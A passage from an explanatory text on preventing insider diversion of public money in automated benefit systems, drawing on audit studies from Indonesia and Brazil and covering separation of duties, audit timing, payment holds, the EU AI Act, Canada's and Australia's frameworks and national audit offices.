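An independent auditor may still miss most of the theft. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a gravel road with roughly $8,800 of public money. A village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen sub-districts, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency was certain to audit them and would read out the results at a public meeting.

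To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples from each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Olken had four short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost without theft.

The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* found that, on average, 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. It also found that making an audit certain reduced this by about 8 percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

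But almost 20 per cent of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that could prove theft in court. Officials in these villages also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives, so some may have switched to favouritism that auditors were less likely to question.

Olken also tried sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but overall losses did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a reason to check their own pay. They had no effect on missing materials, which were not owed to any individual.

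### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine how the municipality has spent federal money. A central office randomly selects the projects they will inspect. If the auditors find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects, they must ask that office for a new order, which makes it hard for them to target enemies or protect friends. The government publishes the reports online and sends them to the authorities that can punish officials.

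Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. An earlier audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. The 8 per cent measures the lasting effect of a past audit, since both groups faced the same risk of a new one. It doesn't show how much corruption there would be without the programme.

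Avis and colleagues modelled politicians' behaviour and attributed 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to the legal consequences of getting caught, and much less to elections. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that audits deter people mainly when a prosecutor or court can act on the findings.

The results for municipal employees are less encouraging. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This matters for automated systems because the person who can change a setting is more likely to be an employee or a contractor than a mayor.

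### From factories and roads to software

A company that hires its own auditor for a decision system it sells, or an agency that commissions a review of its own software, is in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old audit system. The same remedy should work here. A national audit office could assign reviewers at random from an approved list and pay them from a central fund.

Repeating some of the audits would work less well against diversion, because diverted grants are rare. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified 15 readings and an independent agency repeated 20 per cent of all readings, the agency had a 96 per cent chance of repeating at least one false reading. At the invented agency, 1,497 random audits would include about three diverted grants. If a corrupt auditor approved all three, repeating 20 per cent of the audits would have only a 49 per cent chance of including at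 least one of them. The audit office could repeat more audits or add test cases with known faults.

Software is easier to audit than roads in one respect. Engineers had to visit every village, but an auditor can compare the software's settings with the authorised rule every day with almost no effort. However, a road stays in place after the builders leave, while an insider can restore the correct setting the night before the auditors arrive. The auditors therefore need a daily record of past settings from a source the insider can't edit.

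To be independent, auditors also need their own list of cases. At Madagascar's port, an outside company assigned inspectors fairly until insiders stopped some declarations from reaching it.

### Dividing the powers

*Separation of duties* means that no single person controls every step needed to commit a fraud and hide it. The old grant office had it because the clerk, supervisor and cashier did different jobs. In an automated agency, one administrator may be able to change a rule, put it into use and delete the log entry. The table shows how the invented agency could divide these powers, and which version of the 1,200 diversions each division could expose.

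| Power | Who should hold it | What the division could expose | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change rules and settings | The policy department requests a change and developers write it | A developer adds a bonus for one municipality that nobody requested | A corrupt request from the policy department |
| Approve releases | An official outside both groups, who first runs the new version on old cases | The new version approves 1,200 more of last year's applications than the old one | A hidden trigger that no old case sets off |
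| Hold the logs | The agency keeps the log, and the audit office receives its root hash every day | An administrator deletes the override entries for 1,200 grants | Payments that never had an entry |
| Release the money | The treasury, which matches each payment with a decision | Someone adds 1,200 payments after the decision step | A false decision with a proper entry |
| Draw audit samples | The audit office, using the bank's list of payments | The agency's software leaves the 1,200 grants out of its own sample | Auditors who check a grant only against the agency's data |
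| Investigate | An inspectorate that doesn't report to the agency's head | A manager closes an inquiry into changes he ordered | An inspectorate that needs the agency's permission to see the data |
| Suspend payments | A treasury official, at the inspectorate's request | The agency's head lets suspicious payments continue | Money that has already left the receiving accounts |

Requiring a second approval could make corrupt changes much less likely. If, as before, five people can change the settings and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so corruptly in a given year, the agency has a 4.9 per cent chance of a corrupt change that year. If every change also needs approval from one of three release officers, each with the same 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, and the two groups act independently, the risk falls to about 0.15 per cent.

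The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an editor and a release officer may answer to the same director. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the director orders both to cooperate, the total risk rises back to about 1.1 per cent. The release officer should therefore work for a different organisation, or at least have a different superior who decides their pay and promotion.

Emergencies can undo the separation. If payments fail on a Friday night, someone may need to change the program before a release officer is available. The agency can allow this with an emergency account that expires after a few hours and automatically notifies the audit office. A release officer should review the change on Monday, and the audit office should investigate the cause if emergencies happen every week.

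The division of powers also has to cover AI agents. An agent that can write code, approve the release and edit the log holds three of these powers, even if three officials supposedly supervise it. Splitting the powers among three agents with separate accounts may not help much if one administrator writes the instructions for all of them.

### What a month of delay costs

The diversion in the running example costs 100,000 euros a month. The total loss is

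L = r × (t_detect + t_stop)

where r is the monthly loss, t_detect is the time from the first diverted payment to its discovery, and t_stop is the time from discovery until the payments end. If the diversion can begin at any point between two audits, it will on average run for half that interval before the next one.

The table compares annual and monthly audits, assuming that each audit is certain to detect the diversion.

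| Audits | Time to stop payments | Average loss | Loss if the diversion starts just after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 1 month | €700,000 | €1.3 million |
| Monthly | 1 month | €150,000 | €200,000 |
| Annual | 6 months | €1.2 million | €1.8 million |
| Monthly | 6 months | €650,000 | €700,000 |

Monthly audits save 550,000 euros on average, however long the agency takes to stop the payments. But if the agency takes six months, most of the loss under monthly audits occurs after somebody has discovered the scheme. In that case, the agency would save more by stopping payments sooner than by auditing every week.

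An audit of a sample can miss the diversion, so monthly audits cost more if each one has to be as thorough as the annual audit. With the same yearly budget of 1,497 perfect audits, the auditor could check about 125 payments a month. Each month's sample would have a 22 per cent chance of including a diverted grant, so discovery would take four and a half months on average. If payments stopped a month after discovery, the loss would be about 550,000 euros. With an audit sensitivity of 0.2, discovery would take about 20 months on average.

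A corrupt sender of the payment file could take a whole day's grants at once, so faster audits don't help against this. The only protection is a check before the money leaves, such as having the treasury compare payments with decisions.

### Payment in stages

An agency can also limit its losses by paying in stages. The Indonesian villages received 40 per cent of their money at the start, another 40 per cent after accounting for the first payment at a village meeting, and the last 20 per cent after a further meeting. If the invented agency paid its grants in the same proportions and uncovered the whole scheme before the second payment, it would lose 480,000 euros instead of 1.2 million.

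Paying in stages is useful only if somebody makes a real check between them. All the villages in Olken's study received their money in stages, yet on average 24 per cent of the spending went missing. Only 30 to 50 people typically attended the meetings between stages, and most of them were members of the village elite.

Staged payments suit building projects and large contracts better than income support. A builder can show that half a road is finished before receiving the next payment, but a household that needs money for food has no similar milestone to show. Paying by instalments also triples the number of transfers, each of which can go wrong.

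### Halting payments to people who need them

Letting the software halt payments automatically when something looks wrong reduces t_stop almost to zero, but the harm to entitled households depends on how many payments the agency holds.

Suppose an auditor finds one diverted grant and the agency stops all payments for a week. It would hold about 11,500 grants, only 23 of them diverted, and so delay payment to roughly 500 entitled households for each diverted grant it stopped. If the agency knew that all the diversions were in one municipality, it could hold only the 115 grants due there that week, which would delay payment to about four entitled households for each diverted grant stopped.

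For a single suspicious payment, the agency can compare the expected benefit and harm. Let q be the probability that the grant is diverted and h the harm, in euros, of delaying an entitled household's money. If a hold saves the full 1,000 euros, it is worthwhile when

q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × h

With a harm of 200 euros, q has to exceed 16.7 per cent. Flags from the screening model described earlier, which were right 15 per cent of the time, would not justify a hold. If the harm were 100 euros, the threshold would be 9 per cent and the same flags would justify one. The agency therefore can't set its threshold on statistical grounds alone, because it also has to decide how badly a late grant hurts someone. A delay that a family with savings hardly notices could make another lose its home.

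Some alarms are clear enough for an automatic hold. If a payment has no matching decision, the treasury can hold it without affecting anyone else. If the log entry is missing because of a technical fault, a person can restore it within a day. An unusual score is much weaker evidence, so a reviewer should look at it before the agency withholds any money.

An insider can also abuse the power to suspend payments. Halting payments to a municipality run by political opponents can do as much harm as diverting them. A hold should therefore expire after a few days unless the inspectorate confirms it in writing, and the household should learn why its payments were held, how to respond, and where to get emergency help.

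An agency without clerks also needs a way to keep paying people when the system itself is under suspicion. It could return to the last version that a release officer approved, provided the system was compromised after that approval, or make provisional payments to households whose entitlement an outside register confirms. If it has prepared neither, officials will be reluctant to switch off a suspect system because everyone's payments would stop.

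### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to systems it treats as *high-risk*. These include systems for public benefits because, as Recital 58 in the Act's preamble explains, people may need such benefits to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living.

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system operates. Detecting diversion is not among the listed purposes. An unauthorised rule change might count as a substantial modification, so the logs could help an investigator, but the article doesn't require anyone to compare payments with entitlements.

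The organisations that use these systems have duties of their own. Under *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system operates;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise;
- tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them;
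- suspend the system and inform the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Six months is a short time to keep logs needed for detecting diversion. If the invented agency deleted its logs as soon as this rule allowed, an auditor who arrived in December could examine the records for only about 600 of the 1,200 diverted grants. Accounting law may require the agency to keep payment records longer, but not necessarily the details of each automated decision.

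The duty to suspend also fits a faulty product better than a compromised one. It arises when using the system as instructed may create a risk, and an insider who alters the system is not following the instructions. Wrong refusals may well affect fundamental rights, but it is harder to argue that extra payments to accomplices do.

Article 26 requires people to oversee the system, but it doesn't require them to examine each decision. Such a requirement might not reveal much diversion, because reviewers often defer to software.

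The Act's scope leaves further gaps. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, counts systems that decide on benefits or flag applications for fraud checks as high-risk. It excludes systems that assess companies' reimbursement claims, so a false supplier invoice could pass through software that isn't subject to these duties. It also excludes systems that only recommend which official should assess a benefits application. Chalendard and colleagues found manipulation in this kind of assignment at Madagascar's port.

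Many simpler systems, such as the fixed-rule ones in the Swedish audit, probably fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on logs and oversight to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as public benefits. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready. An agency that introduces a learned model in December 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore operate it for more than three and a half years before these duties apply.

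The amended Act also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation they need for their work. An audit office looking for stolen money would have to rely on its powers under national law.

### Canada and Australia

Canada requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a federal department uses an automated decision system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment as a questionnaire with weighted answers. The questions cover, for instance, whether the system affects access to rights or services, uses sensitive personal data, and provides for human oversight and appeals. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs.

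The assessment's questions concern the harm a system could do to the people it assesses. A department answers them before the system starts, so the answers can't reveal a later diversion. The assessment could still reduce the risk of diversion if a higher level led to stricter control over who can change the rules.

Das and colleagues studied the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. The government had published the assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. The researchers compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that publication had not given applicants a usable understanding of how the system reached its results. Applicants instead pieced together explanations from one another's experiences.

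Forum users are not a representative sample, and their theories may be wrong. But the study suggests that a government can publish a lot about a system without enabling outsiders to check a decision. Outsiders would need the rules, the results by group and the history of changes to look for favouritism. Publishing all the rules for sorting visa applications could help fraudsters, however, so an independent auditor may need access to unpublished material.

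In July 2026, Australia announced plans for a framework for automated government decisions. A royal commission had recommended one three years earlier, after investigating Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded money from benefit recipients based on averaged income. The commission called for a clear way to challenge decisions, plain-language explanations, and business rules that experts could examine. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical operation, fairness, bias and ease of use.

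Such measures would have helped the victims of Robodebt, who had good reason to challenge their debts. They would be less useful against diversion, because someone who receives a grant corruptly will not ask for an explanation. An audit body could fill this gap if its mandate also covered payments to people not entitled to them and changes made by insiders.

### How audit offices examine algorithms

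National audit offices are better placed to look for diversion because they track public money, but their work on algorithms has mostly examined how agencies manage them. In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on auditing machine learning, covering everything from project management and data to model development and daily use.

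The Netherlands Court of Audit applied its own framework to nine government algorithms in 2022. It examined governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three met all its basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias, and a risk of data leaks or unauthorised access.

The finding on access is directly relevant to diversion because someone who can enter a system without authorisation may be able to change it. But weak access controls don't prove that anyone has diverted anything, and a system with excellent controls can still have a corrupt administrator.

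An audit office looking for diversion itself would have to test the payments, for example by working out independently who was entitled to a grant. Financial auditors call this *substantive testing*, as opposed to testing an organisation's controls. The audit office needs legal power to obtain data from the bank and the registers without the agency's permission, and staff who can use the data.

It also needs someone to act on the results. Sweden's audit office can recommend changes but not order them, and four years after its critical report the agencies had done little about their missing checks. Such a delay may be tolerable for a management weakness, but a diversion that continued for four years at the invented agency would cost 4.8 million euros. An audit office that finds a diversion should be able to send the evidence directly to a prosecutor and ask the treasury to hold the next payment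 the same day.
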